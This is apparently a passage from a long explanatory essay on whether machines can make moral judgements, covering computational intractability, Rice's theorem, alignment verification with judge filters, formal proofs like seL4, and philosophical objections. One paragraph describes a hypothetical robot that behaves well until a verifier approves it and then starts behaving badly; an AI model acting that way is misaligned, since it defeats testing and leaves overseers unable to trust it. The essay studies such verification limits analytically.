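The first two problems assume that the consequentialist has an oracle that gives the value of any action or combination of actions. Even with this help, she faces the salad problem when she can combine actions. Their order may matter too, since giving an anaesthetic before an operation is better than giving it afterwards. Four actions allow 15 combinations, but 64 plans if order counts.

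Without an oracle, she has to predict the consequences herself. Stenseke illustrates this with a trolley problem that has eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is raining, whether the railway's staff are stressed and whether someone pulls the lever. The probabilities in a network this small are easy to calculate, because eight variables have only 256 combinations. For large networks in general, even approximating the probabilities is NP-hard, but the calculation is tractable if the causes form a simple chain.

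In the table's undecidable problem, an agent sees only part of its situation and wants the best plan for an unlimited future. This is closer to what Passamonti needs than the missing checker, because here the agent's own question is undecidable. But an agent that gives less weight to later consequences can come as close to the best plan as it likes. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, everything after the first 44 steps has less than 1 per cent of the total weight. The agent can ignore those later steps and solve a problem with a limited number of steps, which is decidable but may still be intractable. Many consequentialists would object to this solution because it gives less weight to future people's wellbeing.

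Rules are easier to apply only if the machine can already recognise the acts they forbid. It can then check a plan against a list of those acts in one pass. For a self-driving car, "do not harm others" mostly means avoiding collisions, but a robot in a classroom could harm a child in more ways than anyone can list.

The Golden Rule, "treat others as you would like others to treat you", is also easy to compute in its simplest form. An agent compares each possible action with each of its own preferences, so 20 actions and 50 preferences require 1,000 comparisons. But this version gives bad verdicts. For example, a judge who does not want to go to prison could never send anyone there. If the agent instead considers the preferences of ten other people, with 50 preferences each, it needs 10,000 comparisons, which is still easy for a computer, but finding out what those people want is difficult.

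The last problem in the table comes from game theory. An arrangement is stable if nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. If players may choose at random, every game with finitely many players and options has at least one stable arrangement, but finding the one that is best for the players as a group is NP-hard. Arrangements based on shared signals can be much easier to find. Traffic lights, for example, signal one driver to wait and another to go, and neither has a reason to disobey. Stenseke therefore suggests that designing institutions with good rules may be easier than having each agent calculate the best arrangement.

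Virtue ethics is harder to state as a computational problem, so Stenseke examines only one part of it, learning from experience. Suppose a machine is choosing among N possible rules for telling courageous acts from others, and one of them is right. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that fits all the examples it has seen will be wrong in at most a fraction ε of new cases if the number of examples is at least

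(1/ε) × ln(N/δ),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a million rules, with ε and δ both 0.05, this is about 337 examples. The new cases must resemble the old ones, and finding a rule that fits may still take very long. Someone also has to label the examples correctly. Stenseke concludes that the main problem for moral machine learning is to justify the assumptions that people build into it, which no amount of computing power will do.

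### What follows for human minds?

Stenseke also applies these results to people. He proposes that human moral thinking is limited to problems that are tractable in some reasonable sense, and calls this the Moral Tractability Thesis. These include problems that are hard in general but easy when some part of the input is small, such as the number of people involved. The thesis counts against any theory of moral psychology that implies people routinely solve intractable problems.

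The thesis could also help us decide whom to blame. When someone makes a harmful choice, we can ask whether a person with that much time, memory and information could have found a better one. If not, the harm may be due to the difficulty of the problem rather than bad character. But Stenseke admits that the consequences for people are speculative. People also rely on emotions, habits and institutions, and nobody knows which computational problems, if any, these solve.

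Limited abilities can even make people behave better. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If they know they will play exactly 100 rounds, each has a reason to betray in the last round, so neither has anything to lose by betraying in the 99th, and so on back to the first. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that cooperation can become stable if the players' memories are too small to count the rounds.

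*Bounded Morality*, a paper by Kanwal, Tran and Mineault for a January 2026 workshop, treats limited time and memory as the normal condition of every moral agent. It represents a moral situation as a network of everyone affected and the ways they influence one another. An agent works with a simplified version of this network. The breadth of its reasoning is the number of individuals or groups in that version plus the number of connections between them, and the depth is the number of steps ahead it looks. The work needed to evaluate one course of action is proportional to breadth times depth, so an agent that can do only a fixed amount of work must halve one if it doubles the other.

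A drone might save time by treating three human shields as a single group. In this model, it then cannot choose an action that spares only the one furthest from the target. Kanwal and colleagues call the expected loss from such simplifications "moral regret". The model explains how two agents with the same values can disagree, because one may consider more people while the other looks further ahead.

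Kanwal and colleagues go further and interpret ethical theories as efficient strategies for different situations, instead of as rival accounts of what is right. This fits a utilitarian who follows simple rules to save time, but not someone who thinks that killing one patient to save five violates that patient's rights, because she would still think so with unlimited time to calculate. Moral regret measures how far an agent falls short of a given moral objective, and she and the utilitarian disagree about the objective.

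## Can anyone prove in advance that a machine will act morally?

A machine that always reaches a decision may still make bad ones, and the people who build or rely on it would like to know beforehand whether it will. According to *Ethics and Trust*, the report of a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, people need to be certain that a truly autonomous system will behave safely and ethically. A mathematical proof seems the best way to provide that certainty, but a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 shows that no single method can sort all programs into those that will behave well and those that won't.

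### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of what they compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. What a program computes is the relation between its inputs and outputs, so two programs compute the same thing if they always give the same output for the same input, even if one takes a second and the other a year. Never outputting the word "yes" is a property of what a program computes, whereas being less than a thousand characters long is a property of the program's text, which an algorithm can decide by counting.

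For a moral example, suppose we have a list of forbidden acts, and programs that read a description of a situation and recommend an act. We want a checker that reads the text of any such program and reports whether it has the property "never recommends a forbidden act". To see that no checker can always be right, take any program B and any input y for it, and write a program A that does the following:

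1. A ignores the description it receives and runs B on y.
2. If B stops, A recommends a forbidden act.

If B halts on y, A recommends a forbidden act in every situation. If B runs forever, A never reaches the second step, so it recommends nothing, and therefore nothing forbidden. A has the property if and only if B never halts on y. We could therefore find out whether B halts on y by giving A's text to the checker, without running A. The checker would then solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

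A similar proof works for every other non-trivial property of what programs compute. How we construct A depends on whether a program that never outputs anything has the property. In the example it does, so we made A misbehave if B halts. Such a program lacks the property "recommends a permitted act in every situation", so for this property we make A behave well if B halts. A then has the property if and only if B halts. Rice's theorem also rules out the Moral Checking Machine that Passamonti described in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024), because whether a program ever reaches a decision is part of what it computes.

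### Does it matter how a machine reaches its decisions?

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can reliably contain a superintelligent machine, because no algorithm can tell which programs would harm people. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objected that the theorem covers only what programs compute, and that we also care about how they compute it. He called any collection of programs a "trait". Rice's theorem applies only to semantic traits, which include either all or none of the programs that compute a given thing. All other traits are syntactic.

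Fox thinks being moral is a syntactic trait. He imagines a driverless bus carrying twenty schoolchildren, with less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car full of elderly people. If the program takes too long to decide, the bus goes off the cliff, whatever answer the program would eventually have given. Fox therefore conjectures that moral machines must decide within some time limit. Any program can be made slower without changing its outputs, so if he is right, a moral program and an immoral one can produce the same outputs.

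He also proved two conditions that a non-trivial trait must meet to be decidable. One is that it must be syntactic, though this is not enough. For example, the trait "has an even number of characters and never recommends a forbidden act" is syntactic, because adding a blank space changes a program's length but not its outputs. But an algorithm that could decide this trait could also decide whether any given program ever recommends a forbidden act, after adding a blank space if the program's length was odd.

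The other condition concerns traits that include at least one program together with all its equivalents (the programs that compute the same thing). Such a trait is decidable only if it also includes infinitely many programs without all their equivalents. If there were only finitely many exceptions, we could list and remove them. An algorithm for the original trait would then give us an algorithm for a semantic trait, which Rice's theorem rules out. This condition doesn't apply to a trait with a time limit, because every program has equivalents that are too slow. Fox concludes that it remains open whether an algorithm could recognise moral machines.

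He is right that Rice's theorem does not settle the question, but a time limit does not make the question decidable. The engineer's software with the hidden instruction was guaranteed to run in linear time, and Englert and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always tell whether such software is safe. An algorithm that could identify exactly the programs that stay within such a limit and never recommend a forbidden act would solve the engineer's problem, so no such algorithm exists.

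Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, reached a similar result for robots that never stop working. Each robot repeats a cycle of sensing, computing and acting, with a fixed limit on the number of instructions per cycle. For a rule that allows idling, the proof uses a robot that only runs a few more steps of some program B in each cycle. If B stops, the robot starts to behave like one that breaks the rule. The robot always responds on time, but it obeys the rule forever if and only if B never stops. For a rule that forbids idling, the proof can instead use a robot that obeys the rule until B stops and then idles. The proof assumes that the robot has unlimited memory or can run B on an outside computer.

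### Building machines that we can check

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. An expanded version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, appeared in the journal *Scientific Reports* in May 2025. In both versions, Melo and colleagues assume that there is already a "judge", a program that takes an input and an output and reports whether the output is acceptable. They conclude that no algorithm can decide, for every AI model, whether the model will satisfy the judge on every input. Their proof sketch works only for properties that a silent program lacks, but running the reduction in the other direction, as with the forbidden acts, proves the result for the other properties.

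They do not infer that aligned AI is impossible. They recommend designing a system so that engineers can prove it is aligned, instead of training an arbitrary model and trying to check it afterwards. One way is to start with components that have the desired property and combine them only by operations that preserve it. For example, if two medical programs never recommend a forbidden treatment, then a program that consults one on weekdays and the other at weekends never recommends one either. But a program that recommends both programs' treatments together might, because two drugs that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Engineers therefore have to prove both that the components have the property and that the operations preserve it.

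Melo and colleagues also propose a filter. The judge checks each of the model's outputs before anyone acts on it. If the judge rejects an output, the system instead returns a default that the judge accepts, such as "ask a doctor". The system then satisfies the judge on every input, even if nobody knows whether the model would alone. The model and the judge must both be certain to stop, since otherwise the system might never return an output. There must also be an acceptable output for every input. If real moral dilemmas exist, as Marcus and van Fraassen thought, a strict judge might reject every option in some situations, and the filter would have no default to return.

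The filter makes undecidability much less of a problem than it first seems. Suppose a checker approves a program only if its text shows that every recommendation must pass the judge. The checker never approves a bad program, but it rejects many good ones that lack the filter. Adding the filter to a good program doesn't change its outputs, because the program never recommends a forbidden act. So every good program has an equivalent that the checker approves, although no algorithm can tell which programs were good to begin with. The checker is consistent with Rice's theorem because it tests only a syntactic property, whether the filter is in the right place.

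A filter can also limit behaviour that nobody can predict. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* infers from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. Similarly, people often cannot predict a strong chess program's next move without running the program, but its programmer can still prove that the move will be legal, because the program checks each move against the rules before playing it.

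### Is it enough that a machine always halts?

An AI system's alignment is decidable if the system always stops and its inputs have a maximum length. Melo and colleagues propose that AI systems should be certain to stop, and claim that this would make their alignment decidable, but stopping is not enough. The engineer's software stops on every input, and its safety is still undecidable because there are infinitely many inputs.

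A fixed neural network, the kind of program that underlies most current AI, meets both conditions if its input has a fixed size. It passes the input through a fixed number of layers, each of which performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. If the input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and an algorithm can run the network on all of them and give each result to the judge. A network that reads five sensors with eight bits each has 40 bits of input, or about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. At a million per second, the check would take about 13 days. But even a black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels has 400 bits, and the number of possible inputs is then 121 decimal digits long.

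Quicker methods sometimes exist. Many networks divide their possible inputs into regions, and within each region the output follows a linear formula, so one calculation may cover the whole region. But a large network can have far too many regions to check.

Language models are harder to check when they work as agents, with a program calling the model repeatedly and acting on its answers, because the calls may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a step counter, which would work like the drone's timer. They also suggest including a growing time penalty in the agent's goal, so that the penalty for continuing eventually exceeds any possible reward. The counter is more reliable, because the penalty works only if the agent really pursues the goal it was given, which is what the engineers were trying to establish.

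An agent's judge also has to consider series of acts. For example, a hospital robot might give a patient hourly doses of painkiller that are each acceptable but add up to a dangerous daily total. A judge with access to the robot's whole record can prevent such an overdose.

### A verified system

Engineers have proved that some complicated programs meet their specifications. One is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls how other programs use a computer's memory and processor. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof, checked with the program Isabelle, that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code met a formal specification. The work took about 20 person-years. Rice's theorem did not rule this out, because they needed a proof about only one program, which they had designed with the proof in mind.

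The proof assumed that the hardware worked and that the compiler correctly translated the C code into instructions for the processor. It also covered only what was in the specification, which described how the system should manage other programs, not what those programs should be for. seL4 can run software that sends fraudulent emails as reliably as software that monitors a patient's heart.

### What should the specification contain?

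Suppose engineers prove that a hospital robot never gives anyone more than four grams of paracetamol a day. A patient who has already taken four grams at home receives another gram from the robot and suffers liver damage. The proof is correct, but it covers only the doses in the robot's records, and the moral question concerns all the paracetamol in the patient's body. The engineers can make the robot ask about earlier doses, but the patient may forget or lie. A proof about a program can show how it will respond to the information it receives, but not that the information is true or that the response will have the expected effects.

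People also disagree about what a moral machine should do. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether insulting someone, lying to them or trespassing on their land counts as harm, and how likely a harm must be before a machine has to avoid it. Almost any action could harm someone, so a machine that had to avoid every risk could do nothing. Engineers have to answer such questions before they can prove anything, and a critic who rejects their answers has no reason to accept that the proof shows the machine is moral. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty with their filter.

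Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed theorems and conjectures about what AI systems cannot do and marked which are proven. They list as proven van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's result, about robots that check one another's messages, that nobody can verify the ethics of robots in general. They also list as proven that "bottom-up" ethics, in which machines learn or develop their morality from experience, is intractable. They describe the anticodifiability thesis, which holds that no code can agree with our moral intuitions in all circumstances, as an unproven conjecture in moral philosophy.

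The anticodifiability thesis would be the most damaging of these if it were true. Every specification would require the wrong act in some situation, at least by the standard of our intuitions, and a machine proven to meet its specification would be certain to act wrongly there. A theorem about programs cannot establish or refute the thesis, because the thesis depends on what is morally right.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that a complete guarantee of safety is impossible, because deductive systems have limits and because we do not know the axioms of the physical world. The second reason is much stronger. The limits of deduction did not prevent the proof about seL4, but no proof about a program can rule out a faulty sensor or an unforeseen effect.

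Testing can still give a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose a machine makes 3,000 decisions in randomly chosen cases and none of them breaks a rule. If it broke a rule in one case in a thousand, the probability of such a record would be less than 5 per cent. This is useful evidence if later cases resemble the tested ones and the machine behaves the same way after the test. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen argue that no verifier can reliably judge robots by watching them for a finite time if the robots can keep track of what the verifier has found. A robot could behave well until the verifier approved it and then start behaving badly.

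### Moral without proof

If a machine lacked moral judgement because nobody could prove that it would act morally, people would lack it too. A government that appoints a judge cannot prove that she will never take a bribe. It can look at her record, talk to her colleagues and make rules for removing her if she turns out to be corrupt. She could also behave well only until her appointment was permanent, like the robot that waits for the verifier's approval. None of this is a reason to think that she cannot tell right from wrong. Brcic and Yampolskiy similarly point out that a proof that nobody can perfectly control an advanced AI applies equally to controlling people, and even to controlling oneself.

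Rice's theorem is an especially poor basis for the claim that machines cannot be moral, because it applies only to properties that some programs have. If no program could act morally, an algorithm that always answered "no" would be right about every program. Fox therefore has to argue that moral machines are possible before he can ask whether recognising them is difficult.

A proof of good behaviour does not show that a machine has moral judgement, either. A program that never outputs anything provably never recommends a forbidden act, but it also gives no moral advice. A filtered program may follow every rule on the list only because the judge blocks its bad recommendations.

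We can still reasonably demand stronger evidence from a machine than from a person. We have long experience of how people behave, and a person who passes a driving test usually understands much that the test did not cover. A machine may pass the same test and then fail in a situation that no human driver would find difficult. Its manufacturer may also install the same program in a million cars, so that all of them repeat the same mistake. These would be good reasons to prove whatever engineers can prove about the program and to test the rest even if the halting problem were decidable.

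## Does moral judgement need something that no algorithm has?

Few people would say that a program judges right and wrong if it follows the rules only because a filter blocks its bad recommendations. Some philosophers think moral judgement requires something beyond good behaviour that machines lack. They have suggested a sensitivity that no set of rules can capture, an understanding of what rules mean, free will, consciousness and responsibility. The theorems of Gödel, Church and Turing would support one of these suggestions only if having the missing quality meant being able to answer questions that no algorithm can answer.

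### Judgement without a code

Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, argue that people need to understand the purpose of a rule as well as its words. They illustrate this with a story about the playwright Jean Kerr, who told her three sons before a dinner party not to go into the living room, use the guest towels or leave their bicycles on the front steps. She did not think to tell them not to eat the daisies on the dining table, and they ate them.

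The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that however carefully someone writes a moral code, there will be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that moral judgement needs general principles at all, because a fact that is a reason for an action in one case may not be a reason for it in another. If Anna has borrowed a book from Ben, she normally has a reason to give it back to him, but not if he stole it from a library.

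Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, used this idea against autonomous weapons. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) sets out their argument roughly as follows:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can codify moral judgement, that is, reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
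2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. So no machine can exercise it.

Purves and colleagues mostly defend the second premise. They point out that many philosophers who believe in moral principles also think people need judgement to apply them. W. D. Ross, for example, thought that when two duties conflict, we can only study the situation until we form a considered opinion about which duty matters more.

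Programmers can write more flexible rules than Kerr did. Lanzarone and Gobbo (2008), in *Is Computer Ethics Computable?*, describe a program that classes an action with bad effects as wrong unless it can show that the case is an exception. Injuring someone who has attacked you is an exception, but injuring someone who has merely insulted you is not, because the reaction is disproportionate. The program also classes lying in response to a true accusation as wrong, but withdraws that verdict if someone adds that the lie will save a friend's life. Lanzarone and Gobbo doubt that all of ethics is computable, but think that formalising part of it would show more clearly what is left over. McDowell would expect every such attempt to leave something over, because the program contains only the kinds of exception that its programmers thought of.

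### Uncodifiable does not mean uncomputable

The argument's first premise is the weaker one. Suppose a hospital robot receives a description of each case, at most 1,000 characters long, in an alphabet of 100 characters, so that there are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible descriptions. Suppose also that a wise doctor, with all the sensitivity McDowell has in mind, would call the proposed treatment either right or wrong in every case. Then there is a finite table that pairs each description with her verdict, and a program that looked up each case in the table would always give the same verdict as she would. Nobody could build so large a table, but the task is still computable, as is any task with a finite list of questions.

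McDowell was talking about principles that people could formulate and then apply to cases they had not yet considered, and the table contains no such principles. A critic could reply that the table is still a very long code, but in that sense every finite set of verdicts has a code, and McDowell's claim would be false of all the cases the robot could meet.

If the descriptions can be of any length, no finite table covers them all, and perhaps no algorithm gives the right verdict in every case. But someone would have to prove this, for example by showing that a machine which always gave the right verdict could solve the halting problem. Such a proof exists for the buttons connected to equations, but there all the difficulty is in the arithmetic. People's inability to write down the rules they use does not show that no algorithm could give the right verdicts, because people also cannot state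 the rules by which they recognise a friend's face, and computers recognise faces well.

Computers learned to do this from examples, and engineers can use the same method for moral verdicts. They give a neural network several thousand cases with the doctor's verdicts, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers in the network until the network reproduces most of the verdicts. Nobody states a moral principle, and usually nobody can find one in the finished network. Philosophical Disquisitions made this reply to Purves and colleagues, and added that a computer might one day simulate a whole human brain.

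Seo and Thorson describe a decision that nobody could have written into a code beforehand. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had orders to report any apparent launch to his superiors, but he reported a malfunction, partly because he doubted that a real alarm could have passed the system's 28 or 29 checks so quickly. Seo and Thorson assume that a Turing machine can compute anything the physical world can compute, which is a stronger claim than the Church–Turing thesis. If so, some set of rules would have led to Petrov's decision, but they ask how a programmer could have identified those rules.

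Testing is the way to find out whether a trained network gives good verdicts in new cases. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, recommended an empirical approach to computers that make important decisions about human welfare. He returned to the subject in his 1995 paper *Is Ethics Computable?* The question in that title needs care because the table of verdicts proves that an algorithm can match a wise person's verdicts on any finite set of cases, yet hardly anyone would say that the table judges.

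### Judging for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues accept that an autonomous weapon might make fewer mistakes than a soldier in identifying targets and carrying out decisions. In an example from Philosophical Disquisitions, a soldier with sound moral judgement chooses the wrong target 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and misreads the situation, while a weapon chooses the wrong one 5 per cent of the time.

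Purves and colleagues object that the weapon would still not act for the right reasons. They compare it to a racist who joins the army to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but who only ever kills legitimate targets. His actions conform to the laws of war, yet most of us would not want him in the army. They also compare it to a sociopath who obeys every order without caring about anyone's life. They think this is a serious reason against using autonomous weapons, but that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it.

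They acknowledge the awkward consequence that the objection applies to an improved landmine that could tell soldiers from children, but not to an ordinary one that kills whoever steps on it. Only the improved landmine would choose whom to kill, and it would do so without the right reasons. They answer that the improvement may still be worth having. In a short reply, *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, Simpson (2024) argues that their case against these weapons is unsound.

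Purves and colleagues are right that matching verdicts is not the same as judging for the right reasons, since the table contains no reasons. But the theorems cannot show that every other algorithm lacks reasons too. They concern which outputs an algorithm can produce, and the table produces the same outputs as the wise doctor.

We can change the details of a case to partly test whether a program responds to reasons. If it calls an operation wrong because the patient refused it, the verdict should change when the patient consents, but not when we change her name. A program can pass this test in many more cases than anyone has put in a table. Purves and colleagues would require more, because they think that acting for a reason involves having an attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the action, and they deny that computers have attitudes. Nobody derives this claim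 about minds from a theorem about computation.

### Experiments on AI verdicts

In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. About 900 Americans rated the advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. On average, they rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

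Eyal Aharoni and colleagues had obtained a similar result in 2024. They asked 299 American adults to rate short moral evaluations, without telling them that GPT-4 had written some and people the others. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. When asked afterwards to identify GPT-4's evaluations, the participants did better than chance, possibly because those evaluations seemed too good.

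These experiments measure what people think of a piece of moral writing. A clear and sympathetic answer may get a high rating, or persuade people, even if it is wrong. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT gave contradictory answers about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Its advice still influenced people's judgements, even when they knew it came from a chatbot.

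Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) came closer to testing reasons by varying the wording of moral dilemmas. Most of the language models they tested tended to answer "no", so their advice about the same choice could change with the wording of the question. People did not show this tendency. Those models' verdicts therefore did not depend only on the morally relevant facts. But developers have since replaced most of these models, and better training might remove this defect. People's moral judgements also depend to some extent on irrelevant details, and we do not conclude from this that people have no moral judgement.

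Researchers usually measure progress in AI with benchmarks, which combine a set of test cases with a way of scoring the answers. LaCroix and Luccioni argued in 2025 that nobody can construct a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical. Philosophers invented moral dilemmas to bring out disagreements between theories, so the dilemmas that some researchers had proposed as test cases, such as whom a driverless car should hit, have no agreed answers to score. For example, most people say they would divert a trolley from five people towards one, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. A simple utilitarian theory recommends both actions, while a Kantian theory forbids at least the second. LaCroix and Luccioni also object that scoring answers as correct presupposes objective moral truths. They suggest asking instead which values a system follows and whose values they are.

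They are right about dilemmas, but easier cases can still be informative. A system that recommended torturing children for fun would have failed, whatever the correct theory of ethics is. Such tests are better at exposing bad judgement than at establishing good judgement, in people as well as machines.

### Following a rule

Suppose a teacher shows a child the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks her to go on in the same way. She continues correctly up to 20. Then he asks her to start at 1,000, and she writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008. When he objects, she says she is doing what she did before, because her rule was to add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that.

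This example comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. The child's earlier answers fit the rule she describes, but they also fit infinitely many other rules. The teacher can explain what he meant by "the same way", but she may misunderstand his explanation too. As Seo and Thorson point out, it doesn't help to write a program and say that the rule is whatever the computer does. The computer may have a fault, and we can call its output faulty only if we already know which rule it was supposed to follow.

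Wittgenstein concluded that nobody can follow a rule purely in private. If a person's own impression were the only test, there would be no difference between following a rule and thinking that she was following it. Other people have to be able to correct her, as they correct a new basketball player who stands in the wrong place for a free throw.

Applied to machines, the argument depends on the difference between fitting a rule and following one. A falling rock's motion fits the law of gravity, but the rock does not follow the law and cannot make a mistake about it. Someone might say the same of a computer. Its state changes according to physical laws, and only its users can say whether the result is correct. If the program contains the rule "avoid being violent when possible", it is people who decide whether shouting at someone counts as violence, and their answer may change over time.

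If the Wittgensteinian argument shows that machines cannot make moral judgements, it also shows that they cannot add, since its example is about addition. Moral rules are vaguer, but the argument does not depend on vagueness. The theorems do not support it. Turing's proof assumes that it is clear what a program's instructions require at each step, which the argument disputes.

The argument also leaves open whether a machine could belong to a community that corrects its members. Seo and Thorson wrote in 2022 that the language model GPT-3 did not take part in one, because it had learned from a fixed collection of past texts. They saw nothing to prevent a machine from taking part, and thought other machines could do some of the correcting. Developers now train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and users can ask a chatbot for its reasons and object to them. This is at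 least part of what the argument requires, although a model may not remember a correction after the conversation ends.

Seo and Thorson were more worried about what would happen if machines did join the discussion. Machines reason quickly and are easy to copy, so they might dominate it, and the meanings of moral words might change to suit them. This would be a good reason to limit their part in the discussion, but the worry assumes that they can follow moral rules.

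### Free will and self-prediction

The philosopher Kenneth Himma holds that a moral decision requires free choice and deliberation, according to *Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2025 survey by Reiter, Norman and colleagues. A machine may seem to have no such choice if its program and inputs determine everything it does.

Lucas tried to show that people are different in *The Freedom of the Will* (1970), where he used his argument from Gödel's theorem against determinism. He thought that if physical laws determined all of a person's reasoning, one could in principle represent that reasoning as a formal system. His argument would then apply to that system, but so would Putnam's objection.

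Even a successful argument against determinism would not show that people are free. If an atom in Anna's brain decays at random and this makes her lie, her lie is not determined, but she does not choose it freely. An engineer can also connect a computer to a random physical process, so that the program no longer determines the computer's choices.

In his 2012 paper *A Turing Test for Free Will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd used the theory of computation to argue that even a decision maker whose decisions are fully determined cannot in general know beforehand what it will decide. The reasoning is the same as in the halting theorem, because an agent could apply any general method of prediction to itself and then do the opposite of what the method predicts.

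If a machine has to decide by a deadline, anyone can predict its decision by simulating it. For example, a simulation can show what a drone will decide within its limit of 200 milliseconds. But no method can predict every such machine correctly in much less time than the machine takes to decide, because a machine could be built to run that method on itself before its deadline and then do the opposite of what the method predicts. In many cases, an agent has to deliberate to find out what it will decide.

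Lloyd thought this explains why we feel free. His test has four questions: does the agent make decisions, does it use step-by-step reasoning to make them, can it at least partly simulate its own behaviour and that of others, and can it predict its own decisions? An agent that answers "yes" to the first three and "no" to the last will probably believe it has free will. A computer could truthfully give the same answers.

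Lloyd's argument shows that unpredictability does not set people apart from machines. It does not show that either is free, and many particular decisions are easy to predict. Anna, for example, knows that she will not sell her daughter tomorrow.

Philosophers disagree about what else freedom requires. Compatibilists think a person can act freely even if her action is determined, for example if she acts on her own reasons and would have acted differently if those reasons had been different. Whether a machine can do this depends on how it works, and the theorems do not rule it out. Other philosophers think a free choice must be undetermined and still under the agent's control. They may be right that machines cannot choose in this way, but they need a separate argument that people can.

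### Consciousness

Many people think that machines cannot make moral judgements because they feel nothing. Amanda Sharkey, as reported by Reiter and colleagues, argues that machines do not care about human lives and only decide as if they did. This objection has some force, because it is odd to say that someone judges cruelty to be wrong if she is completely indifferent to it. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* likewise connects moral judgement to action, describing it as the place "where thought becomes practical".

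John Searle's Chinese room, published in 1980, is the best-known argument that computation is not enough for a mind. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book, written in English, for matching symbols with other symbols. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers that a native speaker would accept. He is carrying out a program, but he does not understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Some critics reply that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system may understand Chinese.

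Whether or not Searle is right, his argument assumes that the program answers every question well. If the Chinese room gave excellent moral verdicts, Searle would still deny that it understood them. His objection therefore does not depend on any limit to what algorithms can compute. Of the arguments from the theorems, Penrose's comes closest to linking Searle's objection to such a limit, because Penrose thinks consciousness depends on non-computable physics. But he came to believe in such physics through the Gödelian argument.

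### Agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that something can be a moral agent without having a mind. On their account, an agent must interact with its surroundings, be able to act without someone directing it at each moment, and be able to change how it responds. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm.

An insulin pump could meet these conditions. It measures the patient's blood sugar and delivers insulin without anyone having to approve each dose, and it adjusts its doses as it learns how the patient reacts to meals. Floridi and Sanders propose judging such an agent by whether certain observable quantities stay within set limits. The pump acts well as long as it keeps the patient's blood sugar in a safe range.

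This account is useful for finding the source of a harm and preventing it from happening again. Engineers can repair a dangerous pump or switch it off without deciding whether it deserves blame, so Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. But the account does not refute the view that moral judgement requires consciousness. The pump counts as a moral agent although nobody thinks it understands why a patient's life matters. A critic can accept everything Floridi and Sanders say about the pump and still use "moral agent" to mean something else.

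Moor's later classification avoids some of this disagreement by distinguishing several kinds of agent. An explicit ethical agent identifies the morally relevant facts in a situation and works out what to do, much as a chess program works out a move from the position on the board. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and thoughts that are about things. Moor recommended that engineers try to build explicit ethical agents, and left open whether a machine could be a full ethical agent.

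### Responsibility

Some writers deny that machines are moral agents because we cannot hold them responsible. According to Reiter and colleagues, Hallamaa and Kalliokoski think that responsibility requires the ability to reflect on and control oneself, and that machines lack this ability. Sharkey argues that the people who build and train a machine remain responsible for what it does because they always influence its behaviour. But parents and teachers also influence what a child will do as an adult, and we do not usually hold them responsible for the adult's crimes. Sharkey therefore needs to identify another difference between the two cases, such as the degree of control that engineers have.

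"Responsible" also has several meanings. Daniel Tigard, another philosopher covered in the survey, distinguishes behaving in a socially acceptable way, having a duty, and being a suitable target of reactions such as praise and blame. A machine can plainly behave in a socially acceptable way. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a military robot should be able to interpret people's expressions of blame and respond appropriately. If blaming a robot made it more careful, blame would achieve one of its purposes. People who think blame is appropriate only if the wrongdoer can feel guilt would still object, and their objection is again about consciousness.

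Someone can make moral judgements without being fully responsible for their actions. A six-year-old can judge that it is unfair for her brother to get all the cake, but we do not hold her responsible for her actions as we would an adult. So even if no machine is ever responsible for anything, machines might still be able to make moral judgements. We can also decide who must answer for the harm a robot does without settling whether it can judge, because a law can make its owner or manufacturer liable in either case.
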